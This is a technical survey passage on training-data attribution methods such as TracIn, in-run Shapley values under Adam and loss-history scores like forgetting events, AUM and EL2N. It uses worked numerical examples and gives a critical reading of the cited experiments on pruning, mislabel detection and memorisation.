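$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \eta_c\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_c)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_c)$$

The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant in between. It approximates the parameters at each visit with those at the next checkpoint. Its advantage is that the user can choose the target after training, so the doctor could use it for the misdiagnosed patient if the hospital had saved its checkpoints. It can also score a record that was never in the training set, by estimating the effect the record would have had at each checkpoint.

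The scores depend on which checkpoints go into the sum. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the sum over all updates than the final checkpoint did. Late in training, the loss is flat and the gradients are small. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative than the same number taken at even intervals. On CIFAR-10 photographs, an early checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while a later one put more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

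However, Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that if a training set contains the same example twice, the full sum almost certainly gives the copies different scores, because training uses them at different times. The approximation, TracInCP, compares both copies with the target at the same checkpoints, so their scores are identical. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore consider it the closer estimate of an example's average influence over many possible runs. Pruthi and colleagues also call it an improvement on their idealised definition, since another run would visit the data in a different order.

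Which version is better depends on the use. The order in which a network saw its data belongs in an explanation of that one finished network, but it is an arbitrary basis for paying the people who supplied the data. Two patients with identical records would be paid differently because one record happened to come up earlier. This does not formally break the symmetry axiom, because the two records make different contributions to the in-run game, but few suppliers would find it fair.

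### Pretraining GPT-2 on the Pile

In-run values take little enough computation that Wang and colleagues could score the pretraining data of a language model. They randomly sampled about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection that its makers had already filtered, and used the Pile's held-out texts as the target set. They trained GPT-2 for 20,000 updates of 16 texts each and found that about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without these texts needed about 25% fewer updates to reach a test loss of 3.75. Filtering by influence functions also sped up training, though slightly less, and a larger model, Pythia-410M, gave similar results.

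Some of the removed texts were useless, including many entries from a collection of medical papers that contained only blank spaces, and long strings of digits or symbols. Other removed texts looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these scored badly because the target set contained few texts like them. A negative value alone therefore does not show that a text is low quality.

The values for single texts must also be noisy. The run used about 320,000 texts from a much larger pool, so most of them probably appeared in only one update, and each of those got its value from a single comparison with the target gradient. The faster training shows that the signs were informative on average, but not that a given text would have kept its sign if it had appeared 5,000 updates later.

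The second run lasted 10,000 updates, so the 25% reduction in compute saved at most about 3,300 updates, while the run that produced the values took 20,000. Valuing the data this way therefore saves compute overall only if the cleaned data are then used to train several models or for a much longer run.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how the values changed during training, with a mathematical text as the target. Scientific papers from arXiv soon accounted for a far larger share of the total value than of the Pile. General web pages had positive values in the first few updates, then negative ones, and finally ones near zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that general text first teaches the model basic grammar and common knowledge, and matters less for a specialised target after that. The average size of the values also shrank during training, so a text used late in training gets a small value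 however good it is.

In another experiment they asked whether the values could find the source of a rewritten text. They chose three training texts and had GPT-4, a much stronger language model, produce four versions of each, from a partial copy to a new text on a similar topic. Each version became a target, and they recorded where the original ranked by value among the 320,000 training texts. For comparison, they used influence functions and BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share. Every method ranked the original first when the target was a partial copy or a light paraphrase. The average ranks for the other two versions were:

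| Method | Heavy paraphrase | Similar topic |
|---|---|---|
| In-run values, first order | 32.3 | 145.6 |
| In-run values, second order | 32 | 141.6 |
| Influence functions | 39.3 | 292 |
| BM25 | 1.6 | 20,917.3 |

In the similar-topic case, the original was about a Malaysian band that found new members, and the target was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. The two share few words, but the original ranked in the top 0.05% of the training texts.

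The experiment by Wang and colleagues does not establish their conclusions that training data can contribute substantially to an output that does not resemble it and that copyright holders should sometimes be paid in such cases. It used only three source texts, and GPT-4, not the model under study, wrote the stories. The high rank of the band's text shows that it pushed the parameters in a direction that also helped with a story about musicians. More than a hundred other texts did so more strongly, and the ranks do not measure how much each text contributed to the model's ability.

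Word matching with BM25 was also better than the second-order in-run values at finding texts from the same domain as the target. It beat them on 11 of the Pile's 16 domains, lost on four and tied on one. But the in-run values beat influence functions on 15 of the 16.

In-run values found label errors fairly well in a smaller test. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them with wrong labels, and a network already trained on other photographs. Nearest-neighbour values scored highest at 0.76, followed by in-run values at 0.68, influence functions at 0.65 and retraining-based Shapley values at 0.58, where chance is 0.5. The retraining-based estimate was a weak baseline because it used only 1,000 trainings, which is about enough for one random ordering of the images.

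### Values under Adam

The formulas assume that each update moves the parameters along the sum of the gradients, as in plain gradient descent. Wang and colleagues in fact trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and used the gradient-descent formula as a stand-in. Adam is an optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes, and most language models train with it or a close relative. For every parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient, which gives the updates momentum, and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. The update is

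$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters whose gradients are usually large therefore get relatively shorter steps.

This can change the sign of a value. In the batch of two, suppose that $\sqrt{v}$ is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, and ignore the momentum. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ changes $b$'s gradient from $(1,-4)$ to $(1,-1)$ and its first-order value from −0.1 to +0.05. Example $a$ keeps its value of 0.2, but $b$ is harmful under plain gradient descent and helpful under Adam.

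Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derive in-run values for Adam. The difficulty is that $v_t$ includes the current gradients, so an example affects both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and its contribution depends on what else is in the batch. Ding and colleagues remove this dependence with a fixed-state assumption. They treat the running averages from before the update as given, whichever examples take part, and drop the small effect of the current gradient on the denominator. With the sign reversed as before, the value is

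$$\phi_i \approx \eta\, g_{\text{target}} \cdot \frac{c_1 m_{t-1} + c_2\, g_i}{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}+\epsilon}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are known constants. The formula is linear in $g_i$, so a version of the ghost method can compute it. In their test on GPT-2, this version kept 95% of the speed of ordinary training and used almost no extra memory.

The assumption affects which examples get credit. The momentum term is the same for every example in a batch, so it does not change their ranking. But an example with a gradient of zero would still get a nonzero value, which violates the null-player axiom. With the usual momentum setting, only a tenth of a gradient's weight enters the running average at the example's own update. The other nine tenths act through momentum in later updates, and the formula credits that effect to the examples in later batches.

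Ding and colleagues report several correlations, and they measure different things:

| Pearson correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | Shapley values from retraining with plain gradient descent, and the same values from retraining with Adam |
| 0.11 | Scores computed for gradient descent, and contributions under Adam |
| 0.74 or 0.84 | The gradient-descent in-run formula, and the measured effect of single Adam updates |
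| Above 0.99 | The Adam in-run formula, and the measured effect of single Adam updates |

The values behind the 0.06 are not in-run values. Noise alone might explain the 0.06, which Ding and colleagues take as proof that a data point's value depends on the optimiser. They do not compare two sets of Adam values with each other, and in the *Data Banzhaf* experiments a new random seed alone was enough to scramble such values.

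The 0.11 figure has a similar problem. The abstract presents it as the agreement between gradient-descent scores and true contributions under Adam, but the experimental section seems to describe it as a comparison between two separate training runs, one for each optimiser. If so, the scores come from different networks, which partly explains the low figure.

The last two rows show the error from using the wrong formula more fairly, since both formulas are applied to the same Adam updates. The gradient-descent formula is a usable but clearly worse substitute, with a correlation of 0.74 according to the introduction and 0.84 according to the detailed results. The Adam formula's correlation is above 0.99, so it predicts the effect of a single update almost perfectly, but this result covers only single updates. The ghost version adds some error, since its correlation with the exact Adam formula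 was 0.98 overall and 0.75 in the first ten updates, when the steps are largest.

The practical tests are less clear. Ding and colleagues repeated the search for paraphrased sources with a small language model and about 1,000 training texts. Given a partial copy of a training text, the Adam formula ranked the original 3.4 on average, while the gradient-descent formula ranked it 166.4. The mismatch between formula and optimiser cannot fully explain this poor result, because in the GPT-2 study the gradient-descent formula ranked the original first among 320,000 texts, and that model was also trained with Adam.

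They also removed the lowest-valued examples from 5,000 sentences labelled by sentiment, and retrained. With Adam, removing the lowest 10% gave 88.8% accuracy, against 87.0% after random removal. With 20% removed, the advantage shrank to 0.35 of a percentage point, about three of the 872 test sentences. Ding and colleagues contrast this with plain gradient descent, where accuracy was much lower throughout, but that comparison changes the training method along with the scores. When training also used gradient descent, the gradient-descent scores beat random removal by 2.6 to 5.2 points, a larger gain than with Adam.

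### The effect on the finished model

People who ask how an example influenced a model usually mean the finished model, but the effect of one update changes as training continues. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) formalises the effect on the finished model as trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence. Measuring it requires repeating the training run with the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, leaving the example out of one update, and comparing the final losses on the target.

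Suppose training uses plain gradient descent and the example enters at update $s$ of $T$. If the omission changes the later path only slightly, the effect is approximately

$$\eta_s\, \nabla\ell(z_{\text{target}};\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right] g_i$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's training loss at update $t$. The in-run value compares $g_i$ with the target gradient at the moment of use. This formula compares it with the target gradient at the end, after the product in brackets has carried the change through all the later updates. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the curvature is 1, each later update removes 1% of the change, and after 100 updates only about 37% is left.

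Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how well such formulas predict the real effect. They retrained after leaving out each of 50 or 200 examples and compared the true ranking with the estimated one. They traced the errors to a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, the approximation within the formula, and the hardware.

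The mismatch that mattered most was the optimiser. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW that also follows an example's effect through the running averages, which the fixed-state assumption leaves out. They then compared both versions on models trained with AdamW. These are the rank correlations with the true effects:

| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
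|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit networks with plain gradient descent, the ranking reversed. At a learning rate of 0.001, the small network's correlation was 0.707 with the gradient-descent formula and 0.047 with the AdamW one. So the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser. This is stronger evidence that values depend on the optimiser than the 0.06 from retraining, because each comparison uses one run and checks the formula against a measured result.

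Even with the right optimiser, the small network's correlation at the higher learning rate was only 0.205. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that small parameter changes pass through training linearly. The error grows with the learning rate, because curvature has more effect over larger steps. It also grows with the number of updates after the example, as errors accumulate. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the training data from 512 to 1,024 texts lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. Near the end of training, the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. Errors from rounding and random variation in the GPUs were small.

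Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score from quantities stored during the run. On the digit networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors, so a user could tell which scores to distrust without retraining.

The Llama runs in these experiments used only 512 examples and 64 updates. The formula needs so much memory that the GPT-2 scores came from ten random samples of 512 parameters each. The results suggest that estimates of an early example's effect on the final model would be much worse in real pretraining, which lasts hundreds of thousands of updates.

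The errors also matter for choosing data during training. Deng and colleagues drew a batch of candidates at each update and kept the ones that would lower the target loss most after $K$ further updates. An in-run value corresponds to $K=0$, since it counts only the immediate effect. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's later influence but adds approximation error. On handwritten digits, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

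Scoring examples by their effect only a few updates ahead worked as well as or better than scoring their effect on the final model. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of an instruction dataset and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on questions in several languages. Perplexity was 1.886 with the AdamW formula applied over the next two updates, 1.957 with the AdamW formula applied over a complete earlier run, and 2.152 with TracIn. The comparison of horizons on the digits began at $K=2$, so it does not show how much worse a selector would do with plain in-run values.

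## Scores read from how an example is learned

In-run values and TracIn compare each example's gradient with the gradient of a target. Five widely used scores need no target set and instead summarise a simpler record, how well the model predicts each example's own label during training.

Suppose the hospital's data include a patient labeled "heart disease". The model gives that label probabilities of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 after epochs 1 to 5, respectively.

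### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a change from a right prediction to a wrong one between consecutive updates. If $a_t$ is 1 when the prediction at step $t$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score counts the drops:

$$F = \sum_t \mathbb{1}[a_t > a_{t+1}]$$

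With two classes, the model predicts the label whenever it gives that label a probability above 0.5. Its predictions for the patient are therefore wrong, right, wrong, right, right, which gives one forgetting event, between epochs 2 and 3.

Checking every example after every update would take too much compute, so Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it appears in a batch. They miss any forgetting and relearning in between, which makes their count of forgetting events a lower bound. An example the model never gets right has no forgetting events under the definition, but they rank it as if the model had forgotten it infinitely often.

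The counts are fairly stable: across ten random seeds, the average Pearson correlation between two runs was 0.89. But they depend on the network as well as the data. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns such as pen strokes, learned 92% of the MNIST digits and never forgot them in any of five runs. Toneva and colleagues then rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which removed the local patterns but kept the information, and the share fell to 75%.

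### Confidence and variability

Dataset cartography uses the probabilities themselves. If $p_e$ is the probability of the example's own label at the end of epoch $e$, and there are $E$ epochs, Swayamdipta and colleagues define confidence $\mu$ and variability $\sigma$ as

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}$$

For this patient, confidence is 0.62 and variability is 0.23. Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a map of the dataset. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those low in both are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

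The map always curves, partly because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. This limits the variability of an example with confidence $\mu$ to $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, so variability must be low when confidence is near 0 or 1.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained their language models for only five or six epochs, so each score summarises five or six numbers. On a dataset of commonsense questions, the scores from different random seeds still had an average correlation of at least 0.75.

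### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, designed their score to find wrong labels. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the logits into probabilities. The margin is the logit $z_y$ of the example's own label minus the largest other logit, and the area under the margin is its average over $T$ epochs:

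$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_y^{(t)} - \max_{k\neq y} z_k^{(t)}\right)$$

With two classes, the margin equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The patient's margins are −0.85, 0.85, −0.41, 1.39 and 2.20, and their average is 0.64.

Suppose a photograph of a bird has the label "dog". Updates from this photograph push the network towards "dog", while updates from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The "bird" logit stays higher than the "dog" logit for most of training, so the photograph's average margin is negative.

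The log-odds has no upper limit, so one very confident prediction can dominate the average. If the patient's last probability were 0.999 instead of 0.9, the confidence would rise only from 0.62 to 0.64, but the average margin would rise from 0.64 to 1.58. Networks eventually memorise wrong labels too, so Pleiss and colleagues stop recording before the first cut in the learning rate, about halfway through normal training.

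Pleiss and colleagues also need a cut-off for flagging wrong labels. Zero does not work, because on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had negative scores when 40% of the labels were wrong. Instead, they move some training examples into an extra, made-up class. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, as it does with wrong labels. They then flag any remaining example that scores below the 99th percentile of the fake class, and repeat the procedure with different examples in the fake class to check the ones they moved the first time.

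With $c$ real classes and $N$ examples, the fake class contains $N/(c+1)$ of the examples. That is about 1% of the data when there are 100 classes, but the hospital has only two classes, so it would have to give false labels to 333 of its 1,000 patients in each run.

### The error norm and the gradient norm

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, use a snapshot from early in training instead of the whole history. The error norm, EL2N, is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities $p$ and a vector $y$ that has 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class:

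$$\text{EL2N} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - y\rVert_2$$

At the second epoch, the patient's probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) and the label vector is (1, 0). The difference is (−0.3, 0.3), and its length, the error norm, is 0.42. The norm was 0.99 one epoch earlier and 0.85 one epoch later, so a single snapshot is unreliable. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ in the formula is taken over runs with different starting parameters. Paul and colleagues average ten runs, mostly using snapshots from epoch 10 or 20 of a 200-epoch schedule.

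The gradient norm, GraNd, is the average length of the example's loss gradient, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2$. In a single-layer network, this length is the error norm times the length of the input. If the patient's input is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, the gradient norm at the second epoch is 0.42 × 3 ≈ 1.27. In a deep network, a measure of how strongly the logits respond to the parameters replaces the input's length. EL2N approximates GraNd up to a constant when this response is about the same for every example and the responses of different logits are nearly at right angles. Paul and colleagues found the approximation accurate after a few epochs.

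If the single-layer network gives both classes a probability of 0.5 before training, the patient's error norm is 0.71 under either label, and the gradient norm depends only on the input's length. Paul and colleagues reported that gradient norms computed before training identified useful examples. They withdrew the result after *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) traced it to a bug in a software library.

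### What the scores cost

| Score | What the computer records | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | Whether each prediction is right | One run; on CIFAR-10 the ranking was very stable after 75 of 200 epochs |
| Confidence and variability | Probability of the example's own label | One run, which can stop early |
| Area under the margin | Logits at each epoch | Two runs of about half the normal length |
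| EL2N | Predicted probabilities at one early epoch | About ten short runs |
| GraNd | Gradient length at one early epoch | About ten short runs, plus a separate gradient for every example |

The first three take almost no computation beyond training, but the last two need repeated runs, which take much more. *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) estimates the computation needed to score 1.27 million ImageNet images with ResNet-50, a standard image network. With ten runs of ten epochs, EL2N takes about 3,100 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations) and GraNd takes 6,200. By the same formula, one full 90-epoch training run takes 2,800, so the EL2N scores save computation only if several later models are trained on the reduced dataset.

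Counting forgetting events takes about 310 petaFLOPs in this estimate, but that assumes a single run of ten epochs. Toneva and colleagues considered about 25 epochs reasonable on CIFAR-10.

### Difficulty and contribution

All five scores use the example's own label and no target set. They also depend on the network and the rest of the training data.

Changing the label changes most of the scores. Suppose the model had made the same predictions for the patient, but the record said "no heart disease". The probabilities of the recorded label would then be 0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The confidence would fall to 0.38 and the average margin to −0.64. The number of forgetting events would rise to two, and the error norm at the second epoch to 0.99. The variability would stay at 0.23, because with two classes each probability p becomes 1 − p, which leaves the spread unchanged.

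These scores measure an example's difficulty. *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) describes forgetting and EL2N as measures of how easily a model fits an example, and *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) uses EL2N as a "data difficulty" score. An example may be hard because it is unusual and informative or because its label is wrong, and training on it improves the model's performance on new patients only in the first case.

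Paul and colleagues justify GraNd with a bound on an example's contribution, and the bound shows what the score leaves out. At a single update with learning rate $\eta$, the first-order in-run value is $\eta\, g_{\text{target}}\cdot g_i$, so its size is at most

$$\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{target}}\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert$$

An example with a short gradient therefore has little effect on any target at that update, while one with a long gradient might help a lot, harm a lot or do almost nothing, depending on the gradient's direction.

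In the earlier batch of two, the helpful example $a$ has a gradient of length 2 and the harmful example $b$ has one of length 4.12, so GraNd ranks $b$ first. If the target's gradient pointed the opposite way, both in-run values would change sign, but the GraNd scores would stay the same.

Forgetting counts, confidence, variability, EL2N and GraNd cannot be negative. The area under the margin can, but a negative value means only that the model usually scored another label higher. A correctly diagnosed patient with a rare form of the disease might have a negative margin and still help the model classify similar patients. The scores also do not sum to the model's performance, so a hospital could not use them to divide a payment as it could with Shapley values.

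High-scoring examples can still be useful when most labels are right, since many easy examples are redundant. Freese and Theunissen found that, with heavy label noise, keeping the high scorers ruined accuracy and reversing the ranking largely restored it.

Even the link between difficulty and memorisation is uncertain. A memorisation score measures how much training on an example improves the model's prediction for that same example, so it is a leave-one-out value with the example as its own target. Horoi and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.78 between these scores and EL2N, from work by Sorscher and colleagues, but Paul and colleagues found no correlation on CIFAR-100. Different datasets or networks may explain the disagreement.

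### Adding a target to the history

Nagaraj and colleagues reintroduce a target set but still record only losses. Their score, the correlation of loss differences (CLD), is the Pearson correlation between the changes in a training example's loss from each checkpoint to the next and the corresponding changes in the target set's average loss. In practice, they compare each training example only with target examples of the same class, then keep the highest-scoring training examples in each class.

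The patient's loss is $-\ln p$, which gives 1.20, 0.36, 0.92, 0.22 and 0.11 over the five epochs. The changes are −0.85, +0.56, −0.69 and −0.12. Here are the scores for two invented target sets:

| Target set | Average loss over the five epochs | Changes | Patient's CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.30 | −0.30, −0.10, −0.15, −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Second city | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | −0.20, −0.30, −0.05, −0.05 | −0.52 |

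The score is negative for the second city because the model improved most on that city's patients between epochs 2 and 3, when it forgot this example. The five difficulty scores would be the same for both cities.

Recording the target losses on ImageNet adds about 0.3% to the compute needed to train the small network that produces the scores, according to the formula of Nagaraj and colleagues. When they trained on a tenth of ImageNet, the highest-scoring images gave better accuracy than the lowest-scoring images or those with scores near zero. They still needed 75% of the images to come within half a percentage point of the accuracy with all the data. On CIFAR-100, some competing methods were better for larger subsets, by less than a percentage point.

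The score measures whether two losses change together, but they can fall together because other examples improve both, even if neither example helps the other. Pearson correlation also ignores any constant shift. If the patient's loss rose by 0.05, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30, the correlation with the first city would be 1, although the model got worse on this patient at every step.

Nagaraj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error from training on high-scoring examples. The proof assumes that high correlation aligns the examples' gradients with the target's, and the constant-shift case gives reason to doubt this assumption. They also conclude that high scores are necessary for a good subset, but an upper bound cannot establish that, because a subset with a worse bound may still train well.

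The choice of target set affects the quality of the training subset. Nagaraj and colleagues used published memorisation scores to build several CIFAR-100 target sets of 5,000 images each. Targets made up of the most memorised images, which are often atypical or mislabelled, led to worse training subsets at every subset size. A target set with the same mix of memorisation scores as the whole pool was the most reliable.

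### Learning histories for text generation

A model that generates text learns to predict the text rather than a class label, so its loss on a passage can take the place of the probability of a label. *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions* (Patel and Shanbhag, 2025) uses this loss to compute two scores without human labels or a target set. Difficulty is the average loss over the first few epochs. The memorisation score is the share of transitions from one epoch to the next in which the loss rises from below a threshold $\varepsilon$ to above it.

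If the patient's five losses belonged to a passage of text, its difficulty over the first two epochs would be 0.78. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the loss rises past the threshold once in four steps, so the memorisation score is 0.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the score is zero.

Patel and Shanbhag split the passages at a percentile of each score and treat the four groups differently:

| | Low memorisation score | High memorisation score |
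|---|---|---|
| **Low early loss** | Keep | Reduce weight or remove |
| **High early loss** | Sample more often | Remove |

The name "memorisation score" is misleading because the score counts forgetting. A passage that the model memorises early and never forgets scores zero, although it may be the easiest to extract. Patel and Shanbhag describe the score as a lower bound on influence, which they measure by the squared lengths of the passage's gradients. But their inequality makes influence a lower bound on the score. This inequality is also hard to believe in general, since a passage that the model never fits has large gradients throughout training but a memorisation score of zero.

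They tested the method by planting unique sequences in the training text and trying to extract them from the model. For a small language model trained on synthetic text, removing the 5% of examples with the highest memorisation scores cut the extraction success rate from 100% to 40% and raised perplexity by 0.5%. They do not report the effect of removing a random 5%.

The second test trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and halved the weight of the high-scoring passages. Leakage of held-out benchmark text fell by 30%, and perplexity rose by less than 1%. But training lasted only three epochs, and with two steps between epochs the model could forget each passage at most once, because it would have to relearn a passage before forgetting it again. Every passage therefore scored either 0 or 0.5, so the test could not separate passages that the model forgets often from those it forgets once. The threshold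 for counting a passage as learned was also high, at about 4.7. If that is the loss per token, it corresponds to a perplexity of about 110, so the model could still predict a "learned" passage poorly.

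## Hard, rare or mislabelled: what learning-history scores can tell apart

Suppose three records in the hospital's data have equally poor learning histories, with low confidence and several forgetting events. The first patient has a rare form of heart disease that appears in no other record. The second has symptoms close to the boundary between the two diagnoses. The third is healthy, but a clerk entered "heart disease" by mistake. A score that measures only difficulty cannot separate these records, but the hospital should treat them differently. It should keep the first and look for more like it, keep the second because it helps to place the boundary, and correct or delete the third.

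### The first pruning experiments

Researchers first used the scores to shrink datasets. Toneva and colleagues removed the examples with the fewest forgetting events and retrained from scratch on the rest. Paul and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest EL2N, the early error norm. Both groups could make large cuts:

| Score | Dataset | Share removed | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
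| Forgetting events | MNIST | 80% | None |
| Forgetting events | MNIST with rearranged pixels | 50% | None |
| Forgetting events | CIFAR-10 | 30% | None |
| Forgetting events | CIFAR-10 | 35% | Loss of under 0.2% |
| EL2N | CIFAR-10 | 50% | Slight gain |
| EL2N | CIFAR-100 | 25% | Loss of about 1% |

Paul and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as a 1% drop in one place and as no loss in another. They also trained on the smaller datasets for as many updates as on the full ones, so the final training run used no less compute. Toneva and colleagues found one way to save compute, which was to rank the images with a network that trains in two hours and use the ranking for one that takes eight. The second network stayed close to its full-data accuracy with 30% of CIFAR-10 removed.

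Both groups found that harder examples are generally more useful to keep, but that the very hardest are an exception. When Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 images at a time, the damage grew with the number of forgetting events, except among the most forgotten images, some of which seemed to hurt the model. Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied which part of the ranking they kept. They got the best results by leaving out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when they had randomised 10% of the labels. Finding the best part of the ranking means comparing accuracies on held-out data, so the method still needs a target set.

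Swayamdipta and colleagues found a similar division in text using dataset cartography. They reported that the hard-to-learn region often contained labelling errors, while the ambiguous region contributed most to accuracy on data unlike the training set.

Pruning worked less well on larger datasets. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) tested eight existing scores on ImageNet. Most beat random removal, but only a few matched the accuracy of the full dataset, and they did so with about 80% of the images. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out many uninformative pictures, which may leave less to remove. Pruning with any of the scores also removed more images from some classes than from others, which lowered accuracy until Sorscher and colleagues partly rebalanced the classes.

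### Why rare examples may need memorising

In his long-tail argument, Vitaly Feldman explains why deleting hard examples can reduce accuracy. As Paul and colleagues summarise it, Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, some of which have only one example in the training set. A model can get such an example right only by memorising it, which improves accuracy on new cases if the subpopulation makes up at least roughly $1/N$ of the population, where $N$ is the number of training examples.

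Suppose heart disease has 50 rare forms, each affecting one in 1,000 of the hospital's patients. Together they account for 5% of future patients. With 1,000 training records, each form has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so about 18 forms will have a single record. A model that ignores lone records could misdiagnose everyone with those 18 forms, or 1.8% of future patients.

Now suppose the same 5% of patients is spread over 5,000 forms, each affecting one in 100,000. About 50 of these forms will have a lone record in the training data, but memorising all 50 records would help only 0.05% of future patients. Memorising a wrong label would help nobody. A lone record looks much the same whether it comes from a moderately rare form, a very rare form or a labelling error. The argument therefore supports memorising lone records in general when moderately rare forms are common, but it gives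 no way to tell which records are worth memorising.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the argument on image classifiers. Accuracy fell when they removed the examples with high memorisation scores, which a model predicts well only after training on them.

Horoi and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.78 between these scores and EL2N. That figure comes from the ImageNet comparison by Sorscher and colleagues, who describe the correlation only as above 0.7. Paul and colleagues found no correlation on CIFAR-100, but they compared only 1,015 images. If those images were chosen for their high scores, the narrow range of scores could have hidden a relationship.

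Even a strong correlation between EL2N and memorisation scores would not show that EL2N finds valuable rare examples. Mislabelled examples also get high memorisation scores, because the rest of the data doesn't lead the model to predict their labels. Feldman and Zhang's influence score is better at separating rare examples from mislabelled ones. It measures how much a training example raises the probability of the right label on a test example. A record of a rare form of a disease should help with test patients who have the same form, while a mislabelled record should not. But computing this score requires a target set and a lot of retraining, which learning-history scores were meant to avoid.

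Memorisation can also be short-lived. Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned image models on eight tasks, then merged them by combining their parameters into one model. Late in training, the models mostly memorised a few hard examples, and merging mostly erased this memorisation. Models trained for 256 updates were 1.6 points less accurate on their own tasks than models trained for 2,048, but under three of the merging methods, merging them gave a model about 3 points more accurate than merging the longer-trained ones.

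### Separating wrong labels from rare cases

The area under the margin relies on a difference in how a model learns hard and mislabelled examples. When a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", training on correctly labelled birds steadily pushes the model away from that label. When the photograph shows an uncommon breed of dog, few other images push the model away from the right label. In the average logits that Pleiss and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the hard dogs end up with a positive margin and the mislabelled birds with a strongly negative one.

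The cut-off comes from training examples relabelled as a made-up class. No example belongs in that class, so every one of these labels is certainly wrong. Using random real labels instead would have accidentally corrected some examples that were already mislabelled.

Pleiss and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at random, removed the examples that the method flagged, and retrained. These are the test errors in percent:

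| Dataset | Wrong labels | All the data | Flagged examples removed | Only the uncorrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 25.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| | 40% | 43.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| | 60% | 63.3 | 17.9 | 10.8 |
| | 80% | 83.4 | 45.6 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 50.4 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| | 40% | 62.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| | 60% | 76.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| | 80% | 91.8 | 68.3 | 55.1 |

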